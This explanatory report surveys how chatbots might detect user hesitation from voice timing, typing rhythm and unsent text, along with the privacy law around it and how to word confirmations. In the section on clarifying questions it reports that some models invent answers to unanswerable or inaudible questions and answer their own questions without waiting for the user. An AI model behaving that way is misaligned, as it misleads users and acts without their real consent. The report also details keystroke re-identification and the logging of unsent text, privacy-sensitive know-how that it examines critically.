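According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, the API sends transcript fragments with start and end times in milliseconds, but only for intervals that contain text. If a user is silent for two seconds before answering "yes", the API sends nothing for the silence, and a developer who wants its length has to subtract the end time of the question from the start time of "yes". The result is approximate and may not match what the user heard, because the transcript runs separately from the playback of the assistant's voice.

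The text model that does the harder work may not even get that. Developers can let GPT-Live supply the conversation to an OpenAI model, or have their own application do so. OpenAI says that if the application does it, the notice of a new task contains an identifier and a time but none of the user's words. The application must assemble the request from the transcript, and OpenAI advises keeping enough history to understand short replies such as "yes".

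In the resignation example, the voice model would have heard the two-second gap, but the model or program that sends the letter would probably receive only the question and the word "yes", as a text-only chatbot would, unless the developer calculated the gap and added it. Many developers will also keep organising their applications around turns. OpenAI supports this directly, and Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, reconstructs the user's turns from GPT-Live's transcript.

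GPT-Live can also lose earlier hesitations from its context. The context holds 128,000 tokens, including sound that doesn't appear in the transcript. When it is more than 90% full, the system switches to a fresh copy of the model, which receives the original instructions and up to 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, if available, a summary of older ones. A reluctant tone from half an hour ago would presumably survive only if the summary mentioned it.

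Even safety tests of a voice model may give it a transcript instead of sound. For one set of tests in the system card, OpenAI transcribed recordings of real users, then generated and graded the model's responses. It is unclear from the description whether the model responded to the recordings or the transcripts. If it responded to the transcripts, those tests couldn't show how it responds to a distressed voice speaking calm words. A second set used sound as input, but the speech was synthetic.

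### Waiting is easier to test than understanding

Most tests of full-duplex models measure when the model speaks. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) summarises the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench, which checks whether a model stays quiet during the user's pauses, gives short acknowledgements, takes its turn when the user finishes and responds to interruptions. The main measure is how often the model takes the turn. A good result for pauses shows that the model waited, but not how it interpreted the pause.

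*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) uses recordings of people who hesitate, restart and correct themselves while asking the model to do something. It treats these mostly as obstacles, testing whether fillers such as "um" make the model slower or less accurate and whether pauses make it reply too soon. *InteractionBench* (2026) includes ten items in which the system must stay quiet while the user thinks aloud, then answer correctly when asked.

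Voice models that reply quickly can also be more likely to interrupt a user who has only paused. *D2* (2026) presents a method for converting turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones. Its version of Qwen3-Omni took its turn 99.2% of the time when the user had finished, after about half a second, but it also started talking in almost 79% of the synthetic tests in which the user had only paused. Another model, BayLing-Duplex, did so in about 28%, but it took 5.57 seconds to reply to a finished turn, and a model can avoid interrupting people just by being slow.

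*TurnBench* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for each defining fillers, interruptions and acknowledgements in its own way, without a basis in conversation analysis. "Pause" scores from two benchmarks may therefore measure different things.

Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, went beyond timing by also checking what a model did next. Their benchmark has 4,691 test items, 54% of them from recordings of real conversations. When a user paused, the model first had to stay silent. GPT-5.4 then graded whether its later reply took account of what the user had gone on to say. These are some of the results for 14 models:

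| Model | Stayed silent | Then replied appropriately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 99.8% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 98.0% | 85.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| Grok Voice | 99.2% | 74.3% |
| Moshi | 82.2% | 45.6% |
| FLM-Audio | 95.5% | 18.3% |

The second results column counts only cases where the model stayed silent. GPT-Realtime-2.1 did best on both measures. Dong and colleagues class it as full-duplex, but OpenAI's documentation lists it among the models that normally work with a separate turn detector. A model apparently doesn't need to hear the silence in order to wait and then answer the whole question. The test did not include GPT-Live or Thinking Machines' model.

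Models did much worse when they had to work out what a listener's reaction meant. In some items, the model was explaining something and the user's brief response called for a shorter or simpler explanation. The models correctly kept talking in 85 to 89% of these cases, but only about 5% of those continuations became shorter or simpler. In conversation between people, such small signs of impatience or confusion are much of what a speaker watches for.

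Other benchmarks test whether a model stays silent when it should. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 1,000 generated videos of people who may want help. In 11.3% of the videos, the right response was silence. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall score, 59.6 out of 100. When a remark was addressed to another person instead of the assistant, the five best configurations usually failed to change their decision about whether to respond.

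*Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) describes a test that follows the model's first answer with 100 seconds of silence and records whether the model speaks again and for how long. This catches a model that keeps talking, but it doesn't distinguish a satisfied user from a dismayed one, because the silent audio is the same in both cases.

### Acting on a hesitant "okay"

The test closest to the resignation example is Hear2Act, whose simulated users can hide a reservation behind a hesitant "That could work". Besides text-only models, Liu and colleagues tested two that accept sound, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen2-Audio-7B. A speech synthesiser produced the user's voice. The table gives the average share of conversations that ended with the best option:

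| What the model had to go on | Success |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% |
| Transcript and recording | 15.1% |
| Transcript and an emotion label from a separate program | 29.0% or 32.5%, depending on the program |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgement of whether the user was satisfied | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct answer to that question | 40.5% |

When asked directly, Qwen2.5-Omni correctly identified from the voice whether the user still had reservations in 85% of sampled clips, compared with 92% for human listeners. But it hardly ever acted on this unless the software first made it state that judgement. Timestamps also weren't enough on their own, and a plain statement of what they implied helped a great deal.

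Some of the gain may come from the extra step of reflection rather than from the voice, because Liu and colleagues did not have the models write the same judgement from the transcript alone. Both speech models are small and neither is recent, so larger ones may do better.

Success also depended heavily on the model that made the decision. With only the transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 50.3% of the conversations, while Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded in 42.5% with its written judgement of the voice. The comparison is loose because the text-only models had one more type of question available. With a correct label of the user's state, Claude succeeded in 79.8%.

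This suggests that the voice models in GPT-Live and Thinking Machines' system could add a short note, such as "the user agreed, but hesitantly", when they pass a task to the stronger text model. The note would have to describe the hesitation without guessing the reason. The text model could then check with the user before doing anything irreversible.

Sound may add little when people talk at length. *TellTale* (2026) describes a system for recognising ambivalence and hesitancy in videos of interviews. The clearest signs were verbal hedges, self-corrections and a failure to commit to anything. Features of the voice and face added nothing measurable in development. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* instead measures timing, pitch and loudness directly, partly because counts of fillers from automatic transcripts may be unreliable.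 The voice may matter most in short replies, where the words give fewer clues, which would help reconcile the two papers.

Silence in place of an answer has received less attention. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026) includes it in a written multiple-choice test. In one item, A asks whether B can spare some time at the weekend, B stays silent, and the model must choose what the silence means, for example that B is willing. Because the silence is described in the text, the item tests interpretation but not whether a model would notice a silence on its own.

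None of these benchmarks tests a model with the same "yes" after a short gap and after a long one, as Roberts and colleagues did with human listeners. A full-duplex model receives all the input it needs for the same test. Researchers could ask it to rate the speaker's willingness, then give it a task such as sending the resignation letter and count how often it asks for confirmation first.

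## What does typing data expose about a person, and what does the law say?

Typing rhythm can help identify a person even if the record leaves out the characters typed. It also contains signs of Parkinson's disease, but healthy people show similar signs far too often for it to diagnose the disease. Its link with low mood is inconsistent. In the EU, employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from typing patterns, but the ban doesn't cover inferring them from the words alone. In the US, protection depends largely on the state.

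### Recognising people by their typing

People differ in how long they hold each key and how quickly they move to the next. Software can measure both and score how closely new typing matches a person's earlier samples. Someone has to decide how high a score counts as a match. Raising that threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users.

The *equal error rate* is a system's error rate when its threshold is set so that it wrongly rejects genuine users and wrongly accepts other people at the same rate. An equal error rate of 3.33% means the system rejects about 33 of every 1,000 genuine attempts and accepts about 33 of every 1,000 attempts by other people. Random guessing would give 50%.

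In 2021 a neural network called TypeNet showed that this kind of recognition could work with hundreds of thousands of people. *Type2Branch* (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that roughly halved TypeNet's error on physical keyboards and cut it by about three quarters on phones. Both figures come from a public benchmark, described in *KVC-onGoing* (2024), with typing from more than 185,000 people. None of the people in the final test had contributed to the training data. For each person, the system had five samples of about 50 characters to compare against, roughly as much text as five short chatbot messages.

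Recognising people by their typing is harder when they change devices or type very little. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2026) used people's typing on a phone, plus a limited amount from a tablet, to recognise them on the tablet. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared four recognition systems after people had typed 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks.

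| Test | Typing compared | People | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeNet, physical keyboards | Copied sentences | 15,000 | 6.76% |
| Type2Branch, physical keyboards | Copied sentences | 15,000 | 3.33% |
| TypeNet, phones | Copied sentences | 5,000 | 13.95% |
| Type2Branch, phones | Copied sentences | 5,000 | 3.61% |
| From phone to tablet | Samples of 150 key presses | 114 | 14.2% |
| Passwords, same week | 6 to 12 characters | 85 | 14.6–27.2% |
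| Passwords, seven weeks later | 6 to 12 characters | 85 | 25.5–37.1% |

The reply "ok yes" has only six characters, so its typing alone would be little help in identifying who wrote it. A month of conversations would help much more. The password results also show that a person's typing rhythm drifts within weeks, but a chatbot in regular use would keep receiving fresh samples.

González and colleagues also report an error of 0.77% on physical keyboards when each person has their own threshold. That figure is optimistic because they calculated each threshold from the same scores they used for the test. A real service would have to set the threshold before knowing which attempts were genuine.

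Even a small error rate makes it hard to identify one person among many. Suppose an investigator has a sample of someone's typing and wants to find that person's account among 15,000. At a threshold that wrongly matches 1% of other people, Type2Branch would match about 150 wrong accounts and still miss the right one 12% of the time. A stricter threshold of 0.1% would leave about 15 wrong accounts, but Type2Branch would then miss the right one 44% of the time.

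A person is much easier to identify from typing when the group is small. When only one of 21 samples came from the right person, Type2Branch ranked that sample first 98% of the time on physical keyboards and 96% on phones. Half of the other samples came from people of the same gender and similar age. A company could probably use typing this way to tell which family member was using a shared account.

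Typing data could also link accounts that someone wants to keep separate. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020) explored matching typing from anonymous and verified accounts, and González and colleagues suggest using such links to combat online harassment and child grooming. The same technique would work on someone who keeps a second account for health questions.

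The benchmark may overstate these systems' accuracy because participants memorised sentences and copied them out, whereas chatbot users compose as they type. González and colleagues cite research in which copied and composed text proved equally useful for training. But when they adapted their desktop system to other collections of typing, the average error ranged from 1.6% to 9.1% and was highest for a collection of free typing. Each of those tests involved only ten people, so the figures are rough.

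### Removing the characters

A company could delete the characters from its typing records and keep only the time of each press and release. This would hide what a person wrote but keep the rhythm that helps identify them. The neural networks in Parkinson and colleagues' study used only timing, although they compared only samples of the same password. Type2Branch also used the identity of each key, so its error would probably be higher than 3.33% without the characters.

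A chatbot company, however, usually has the message too. If a log records six text keys followed by send, and the message is "ok yes", anyone with both can work out which key was which. Only the deleted text remains hidden, and timing may give clues even to that, since the interval between two keys depends partly on where they are on the keyboard.

Removing the user's name from a typing record doesn't make it anonymous, because anyone who has a named sample of that person's typing can compare the two. Under EU data-protection law, information about a person is anonymous only if nobody could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. A long typing record will often fail that test. A single reply delay reveals much less because it contains no rhythm to compare.

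Timing can also leak through encrypted traffic when an app sends data as the user types, because an eavesdropper who can't read the packets can still see when each one is sent.

### Signs of illness

Parkinson's disease slows movement and impairs fine control of the fingers, so it can affect how someone types. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, a 2022 meta-analysis, combined the results of 29 systems for detecting the disease from typing. On average, they correctly identified 86% of people with the disease and 83% of people without it. The averages for mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease were similar, at 85% and 82%, but came from fewer systems.

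Typing tests for Parkinson's disease are less accurate outside the clinic. *Screening of Parkinsonian subtle fine-motor impairment from touchscreen typing via deep learning* cites a system that scores people on how long they hold each key. Given one person with Parkinson's and one without, it would score the person with the disease higher 83% of the time if they typed in a clinic, and 76% if they typed at home. According to *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology*, one home test recognised 73% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 69% of people without it.

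Most of the people such a system flagged would not have Parkinson's. If a chatbot had 10,000 users and 1% of them had the disease, a system with the average accuracy in the meta-analysis would flag 86 of the 100 who had it and 1,683 of the 9,900 who didn't. Only one in 20 flagged users would have the disease. At the accuracy of the home test, one in 43 would.

A doctor could follow up such a result with an examination, but an insurer or advertiser might not. A healthy user who was wrongly flagged would have no way of knowing why they received a worse offer. The privacy risk therefore includes false conclusions as well as true ones.

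Typing recorded over many days can reveal more than a single session. *Day-to-day variability in naturalistic key-hold duration* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 people with Parkinson's who had let an app record their everyday typing on Windows computers. The public data contains key timings and which side of the keyboard each key was on, but not the characters typed. Participants had rated the effect of the disease as mild, medium or severe.

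Each step up that scale was associated with about 32% more day-to-day variation in a person's average key-hold time. The average itself did not differ reliably between the groups. The relevant sign was therefore detectable only in a record covering several days, and it was still detectable after the characters were removed.

Everyone in that analysis already reported having Parkinson's, so the result doesn't show that the measure can detect the disease in others. Only ten people rated the effect as severe, and they rated it once, not each time their typing changed. Wang and colleagues call for further tests against repeated clinical measurements.

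Researchers have looked for signs of many other conditions in phone typing. *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability* lists studies of multiple sclerosis, bipolar disorder and loneliness, among others. The existence of these studies doesn't mean that typing reliably reveals the conditions, as the research on depression shows.

### Low mood and emotion

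Depression can slow people down or make them restless, and either might show in their typing. *Tapping into truth* (Braund, Bal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 895 Australian adolescents, who copied a passage on their phones for 30 seconds and filled in a depression questionnaire. Neither slowness nor restlessness was significantly associated with typing speed. Those who reported changes in appetite typed slightly faster, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and the study tested many combinations.

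Braund and colleagues review earlier studies whose findings conflict. One study found that people with more depressive symptoms typed more slowly. Another found that individuals slowed down as their symptoms worsened, but found no difference when it compared people with each other. A third, by Braund's group, found that adolescents with more symptoms typed faster, but the association was weak and disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons.

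The 2022 meta-analysis reports a high average accuracy for psychiatric conditions, but that average comes from only four systems. It is also easier to tell people with a diagnosis from those without one than to estimate how low someone feels on a particular evening. A chatbot that decided from a few slow messages that a user was depressed would have little evidence.

For emotions, the 2011 study by Epp, Lippold and Mandryk is still the closest to the resignation example. Participants reported their feelings during everyday computer use while software recorded their typing. The best classifiers distinguished two levels each of confidence, hesitance, sadness and several other states with 77 to 88% accuracy. The study was small, and overall accuracy doesn't show how often a system would falsely detect a rare feeling.

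Tiredness or an unfamiliar subject could also mislead such a system. Even a wrong guess may matter to the user, because a company may act on it or store it.

### Text that people never send

Typing rhythm needs analysis before it reveals anything, but unsent text can be read directly. It may contain an insult the writer decided against, a diagnosis, or a password typed into the wrong box. People who delete such text have usually decided not to share it.

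Das and Kramer (2013), two researchers working with Facebook, collected data from 3.9 million users over 17 days for *Self-Censorship on Facebook*. They found that 71% of users abandoned at least one post or comment after starting to write it. Users abandoned 33% of all potential posts, according to the study's figure quoted in HuffPost's *Self-Censorship on Facebook is Common, Study Finds*. Users held back posts more often than comments, especially status updates and posts to groups, where it may be harder to know who will read them.

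The researchers counted text as abandoned if a user typed more than five characters and shared nothing within ten minutes. According to The Independent, they recorded only a yes or no, not keystrokes or content, so they couldn't tell a confession from a half-written birthday greeting. Someone who was interrupted and posted the same words 15 minutes later would also count as having censored themselves. According to Outside the Beltway's *29% of Facebook Users Have No Filter Whatsoever*, Das and Kramer warned that their method probably produced many such false positives.

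The researchers found social patterns even in this minimal record once they combined it with profiles. For example, men abandoned more posts than women, and people with more politically diverse friends generally abandoned fewer. The study also shows that a website can detect abandoned text without storing it. But code that can count the characters in a text box can also read them, and users can't tell which it does by looking at the box.

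Some customer-service software shows staff unsent text. In 2018 the writer Tom Scocca asked a mattress company a fairly complicated question in a chat window and got an answer one second later. Smart Customer Service's *Agents Can See What Customers Type in Live Chats* reports that the news site Gizmodo then asked an agent and learned that agents see a preview of what customers are typing.

Several companies document such a feature openly:

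- Google Cloud's *Message Preview* shows a customer's unsent text in a bubble with a dashed border, so that an agent can start looking up an order or account.
- Oracle's *Enable Sneak Preview* describes a feature that is off by default. Once a business turns it on, the chat sends the current text to the agent every three seconds, unless the business chooses another interval. Oracle advises using it only in line with the company's privacy and security requirements.
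- JivoChat's *How can I see what visitors type before they send it* describes a preview in its paid Pro edition that is on by default.
- WhosOn's *Chat preview* promotes the feature partly as a way to find out a customer's "real mood" from what they delete.

The usual justification is speed, and a customer waiting for a refund may well benefit. WhosOn's justification is harder to defend because it depends on the idea that words a customer chose not to send are better evidence than the message they sent.

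If the resignation assistant had used Oracle's default interval, it would have taken about five snapshots during the user's 15 seconds of typing. At least one would probably have contained part of "I'm not sure I". These products send previews to human agents. Their documentation shows that the technology is ordinary and needs no new kind of AI, but not that general chatbots use it. Chatbots that interject while a user is typing, such as OverlapBot, also need access to unsent text.

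### What chatbot companies say they collect

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention because its privacy policy listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the data it collected, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*. At the time, the policies of Google, Meta and OpenAI did not mention keystrokes.

DeepSeek dropped the clause on typing patterns from its privacy policy on 14 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged*. South Korea's data-protection regulator was then investigating the company. DeepSeek said it had never collected typing patterns in any country and had included the clause prematurely while designing the service, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete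 mishandled user information* (2025). The article doesn't report that the regulator checked this claim.

The explanation is plausible, because the wording also appears in California's consumer privacy law, which defines biometric information to include "keystroke patterns or rhythms" that contain identifying information. A lawyer who wanted a policy to cover every category in the law might have copied the phrase whether or not the software recorded such data.

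DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 10 February, describes automatically collected data in general terms, giving IP addresses, device identifiers and cookies as examples. It also says the services are not designed or intended to process sensitive data, including biometric data. That describes what the services are meant to do, and typing times may not count as biometric data unless someone uses them to identify people.

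A company could still record keystrokes if its privacy policy doesn't mention them, because policies often use broad categories, such as information about how people use a service, that could include typing times or deletions. If a policy does mention keystrokes, the company reserves the right to collect them, but the policy doesn't show whether it does so or gives the data to a language model.

A technically minded user can use a web browser's developer tools to see what data, if any, a page sends while they type, before they press send. They can't see what the company does with the data afterwards.

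### European law

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, a broad category that covers personal data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count keystroke patterns as biometric data and interpret the ban as covering intentions as well as emotions, although Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act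 restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* notes that the ban also covers recruitment and probation periods.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may read the Act differently. On the Commission's reading, the ban would apply as follows to a chatbot that an employer provides for its staff:

| What the chatbot does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Infers from typing rhythm that an employee is angry | Yes |
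| Infers from the words of a message that an employee is angry | No, because the words are not biometric data |
| Infers from typing rhythm that an employee is tired | No, because tiredness is a physical state |
| Infers from a long reply delay that an employee agreed reluctantly | Unclear |

The last case is unclear for two reasons. A single delay may be too little to count as biometric data, although comparing it with the employee's usual delays comes closer to analysing their behaviour. Reluctance is also hard to classify. It may involve an emotion such as anxiety, or an intention not to cooperate, but the employee may just be unsure of the facts. A program that only records that a reply took 60 seconds infers nothing, so it should fall outside the ban.

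Oddly, an employer may analyse people's words without breaching this ban, even though words often reveal feelings more clearly than typing does. One argument for treating the two differently is that people can choose to leave a feeling out of their words but have much less control over their typing rhythm.

Emotion recognition is generally legal outside work and education, but other rules apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act does not prohibit every such system. A consumer chatbot that inferred emotions from typing would be in the Act's high-risk category, which requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. Whoever deployed the chatbot would also have to tell users about the emotion recognition.

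The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both sets of duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest, but not the duty to tell people about emotion recognition.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies alongside the AI Act but defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that must allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A bank that recognises customers by their typing would need an exception, but a chatbot that used the same timings only to guess expertise might not.

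The timings are still personal data if they relate to an identifiable user, so the company needs a legal basis for recording them, must explain why it records them, and may keep only what that purpose requires. If the company used them to infer Parkinson's disease, the stricter rules for health data would apply. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that special protection can cover data that reveals sensitive facts only indirectly.

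A practice that escapes the AI Act's bans can therefore still be illegal, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in the introduction to its series, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. An employer who logged every deleted sentence to look for disloyal staff could avoid the emotion ban by analysing only the words, but would find it very hard to justify the log under the GDPR.

### US law

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. Most lawsuits rely on a state law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent and allows people to sue. It lists fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face, but not typing rhythm. A voice assistant that created a voiceprint could therefore fall under the Illinois law, while a chatbot that recognised the same person by their typing probably wouldn't.

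California's consumer privacy law covers typing rhythm. It applies mainly to larger businesses and gives people the right to see and delete their data and to limit some uses. It doesn't ban emotion recognition, and people can't sue under it merely because a company recorded their typing without asking.

Lawyers have therefore turned to older laws against wiretapping. Federal law generally allows a recording if one party consents. California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 requires consent from all parties before anyone reads a communication in transit, and lets people claim $5,000 per violation. Website visitors have used it to sue businesses whose chat windows run on another company's software. Courts must then decide whether that company is a tool of the business, like a tape recorder, or an outsider listening in.

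Three federal rulings from 2025 show how much depends on the details:

- In *Ambriz v. Google*, a judge in California let a case proceed over AI software that transcribes and analyses customer-service calls. At that early stage, it was enough that Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes.
- In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, an appeals court ruled for the shoe company Converse. The customer had no evidence that Salesforce, which supplied the chat software, had read her messages in transit.
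- In *Popa v. Microsoft*, the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case over software that recorded a visitor's clicks, mouse movements and typing on a pet-supplies website. The visitor had not shown the kind of concrete harm that a federal lawsuit requires.

The *Popa* ruling makes it harder to sue in federal court over typing data alone, but a chatbot user might have a stronger case than someone shopping for pet food. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels, so a deleted message may contain the kind of private detail that the pet-shop recording lacked.

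None of the three cases depended on whether text that a user deletes before sending is a communication. A user could argue that it becomes one when the page transmits it to a server. The company could reply that the user never addressed the text to anyone, or that the company was the intended recipient of the conversation. The second reply is a serious obstacle to wiretap claims against a chatbot company that records typing on its own website, because wiretap laws mainly restrict outsiders who intercept other people's conversations.

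## How could a chatbot allow for hesitation while recording little or nothing?

A chatbot can allow for hesitation without detecting it by asking before it takes a step that is hard to undo, wording the question so that "no" is easy to say, and leaving time to cancel. However, models don't reliably ask when they should, and a question can make people check the result less carefully. Timing data would help mainly with moderately important decisions, because an assistant should confirm serious ones whether or not the user hesitated.

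### Wording the question

In the resignation example, "Shall I send the resignation letter now?" makes "yes" the easy answer. Following it with "Are you sure?" has the same fault, since someone who reluctantly typed "ok yes" can easily type "yes" again. "Shall I send it now, or keep it as a draft until tomorrow?" is better, because "ok yes" doesn't answer it and the user has to choose. The assistant could also ask how sure the user is on a scale from one to five, though a user who feels hurried may just pick five.

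The best-known test of such wording comes from medicine. About 40% of patients bring more than one concern to a visit for an acute problem, according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary of the trial, and doctors often leave some unaddressed. For *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) recruited 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a Pennsylvania town. The 224 patients in the study listed their concerns before the visit. Each doctor saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask later patients after they had described their main problem. One was "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" and the other replaced "anything" with "something".

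When doctors asked patients with more than one concern about "something else", 90% said yes, compared with 53% when they asked about "anything else". The "something" question reduced unmet concerns by 78% compared with the usual visits, while the "anything" question made no significant difference (p = 0.122). Neither made visits longer. The usual explanation is that "any" is associated with negative statements, such as "I don't have any pain", and so suggests that the doctor expects a "no".

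*Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, by Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, reports a similar comparison with 21 British doctors and 320 patients, in which the choice of word made no apparent difference. But only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising everything they had planned to, so better wording could have helped very few of them. Leydon and colleagues suggest that asking early may matter more than the exact word. Stuart (2018) cites research showing that doctors commonly ask about further concerns near the end of a visit, when patients take the question as a sign that the visit is over. A chatbot that closes with "Is there anything else I can help with?" uses the weaker wording at the weaker point in the conversation.

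The American trial shows that one word can change how many people speak up, but those patients had already written down what was bothering them. A user with a half-formed doubt may have nothing ready to say. A question that leans towards "yes" may draw out more concerns, but it can also work against the user, because wording such as "You'd like me to send it now, wouldn't you?" may make them more likely to consent.

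Giving people the words for a refusal may help more than just telling them they can refuse. In *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) had an experimenter ask participants to unlock their phones and hand them over. The experimenter told some participants that they could refuse, and told others that they could refuse by saying "I'd rather not." Across two experiments with 497 people, the second group felt slightly freer to say no (4.71 against 4.25 out of 7 in the first experiment, 4.83 against 4.51 in the second). Somewhat fewer of them handed over the phone, but the difference was not significant in either experiment.

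People probably need less help refusing a chatbot than refusing someone who is holding out a basket for their phone. Still, a "Keep as draft" button beside "Send now" is easy to add and gives them words for refusing.

### Do models ask when they should?

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, April 2026) tested five models on 2,511 maths problems with an answer and 2,600 without one. One unanswerable problem was how many crayons Faye has if she puts minus six in each row. In each conversation, the user posed a problem, the model replied, the user questioned the reply, and the model replied again.

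| Model | Recognised that a problem had no answer | Kept a correct answer after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | Over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 98% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | At least 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 18% | 57% |

The last column covers problems that had an answer. When GPT-4o gave a number for an unanswerable problem and the user questioned it, the model repeated that number about three quarters of the time. DeepSeek corrected itself in about half of such cases, but it also gave up many correct answers.

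The instructions may have made the models look worse by telling each one to put its final answer in a box, which encourages giving a number even where none makes sense. The models did mention a problem in 42 to 70% of their wrong answers, by an automatic estimate. All five are older than the models most people now use. Both kinds of failure still matter for hesitation, because a model that ignores "Are you sure?" would probably ignore a note that the user had paused, and one that abandons correct answers might back out of sending a letter that the user wanted sent.

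In January 2026, Huang, Xu and colleagues did a similar test with seven speech models in *Pardon?*. They used noise to cover the crucial word in a recording, so that a speaker's line became "I like [noise] the most", and asked the model for that speaker's favourite food. A model earned a full point for identifying what was missing and asking about it, and half a point for a general "I don't know".

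With short dialogues, Gemini 2.5 answered 99.5% of questions correctly when the crucial word was audible but scored only 63 out of 100 when it was not. GPT-4o's figures were 91.5% and 25, and Qwen2.5-Omni's were 77.3% and 1. With longer recordings, Gemini's score for missing words fell to 11, below GPT-4o's 36. The models often invented an answer, although admitting ignorance every time would have earned at least 50 out of 100. Giving only half a point for such an admission seems harsh, because the person asking may not have made the recording and might be unable to supply the word, but this doesn't explain most of the lost points.

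Models can also ask questions badly or too late. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes models that ask a question and then supply a plausible answer without waiting for the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that a question about the goal of a long task is useful only in roughly the first tenth of the work. In 300 sessions where models could ask at any time, they asked about goals far later than that, and one leading model asked no questions.

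When a chatbot can send something like a resignation letter, building a confirmation step into the software is safer than relying on the model to ask for it. The developer can program the email software to send the letter only after the user presses a button.

### What a question costs

A question takes time to read and answer, and it can change how people treat what comes next. In an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an assistant helped 180 people with everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. It first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement shown on the screen, such as by proposing a two-week installation when the user had one week.

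| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions were also more satisfied. Some of their extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant followed their stated preferences but chose at random for the other group. But they also accepted a faulty recommendation more often when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it didn't (43%). Apparently, answering a question about installation made people assume the assistant had got the installation right.

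An assistant that asks whether a resignation letter should sound warm or formal may make the user less likely to notice a wrong leaving date. The final confirmation should show the recipient, the date and the letter so the user can check them.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates whether to ask the user a question before acting. The system lists several guesses about what the user wants, simulates how the user might answer, and estimates how much the answer would improve its action. It asks only if that improvement outweighs a penalty for asking, and otherwise acts at once.

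In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the system relied on corrections and asked less. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions the more effort they put into reasoning, apparently because that effort went into composing an answer. Language models played all the users, so the system has not yet been tested on real people, who can be impatient.

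### A wrong guess and a missed one

The same reasoning shows when a record of hesitation would be useful. With the invented detector from earlier, 28% of the people it flags are reluctant (7 of 25), as are 4% of the others (3 of 75). Suppose that a confirming question takes ten seconds of the user's time and always brings reluctance to light. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of reluctance, multiplied by the cost of acting against the user's wishes, exceeds ten seconds:

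- For people the detector flags, the mistake must cost more than 10 / 0.28 ≈ 36 seconds.
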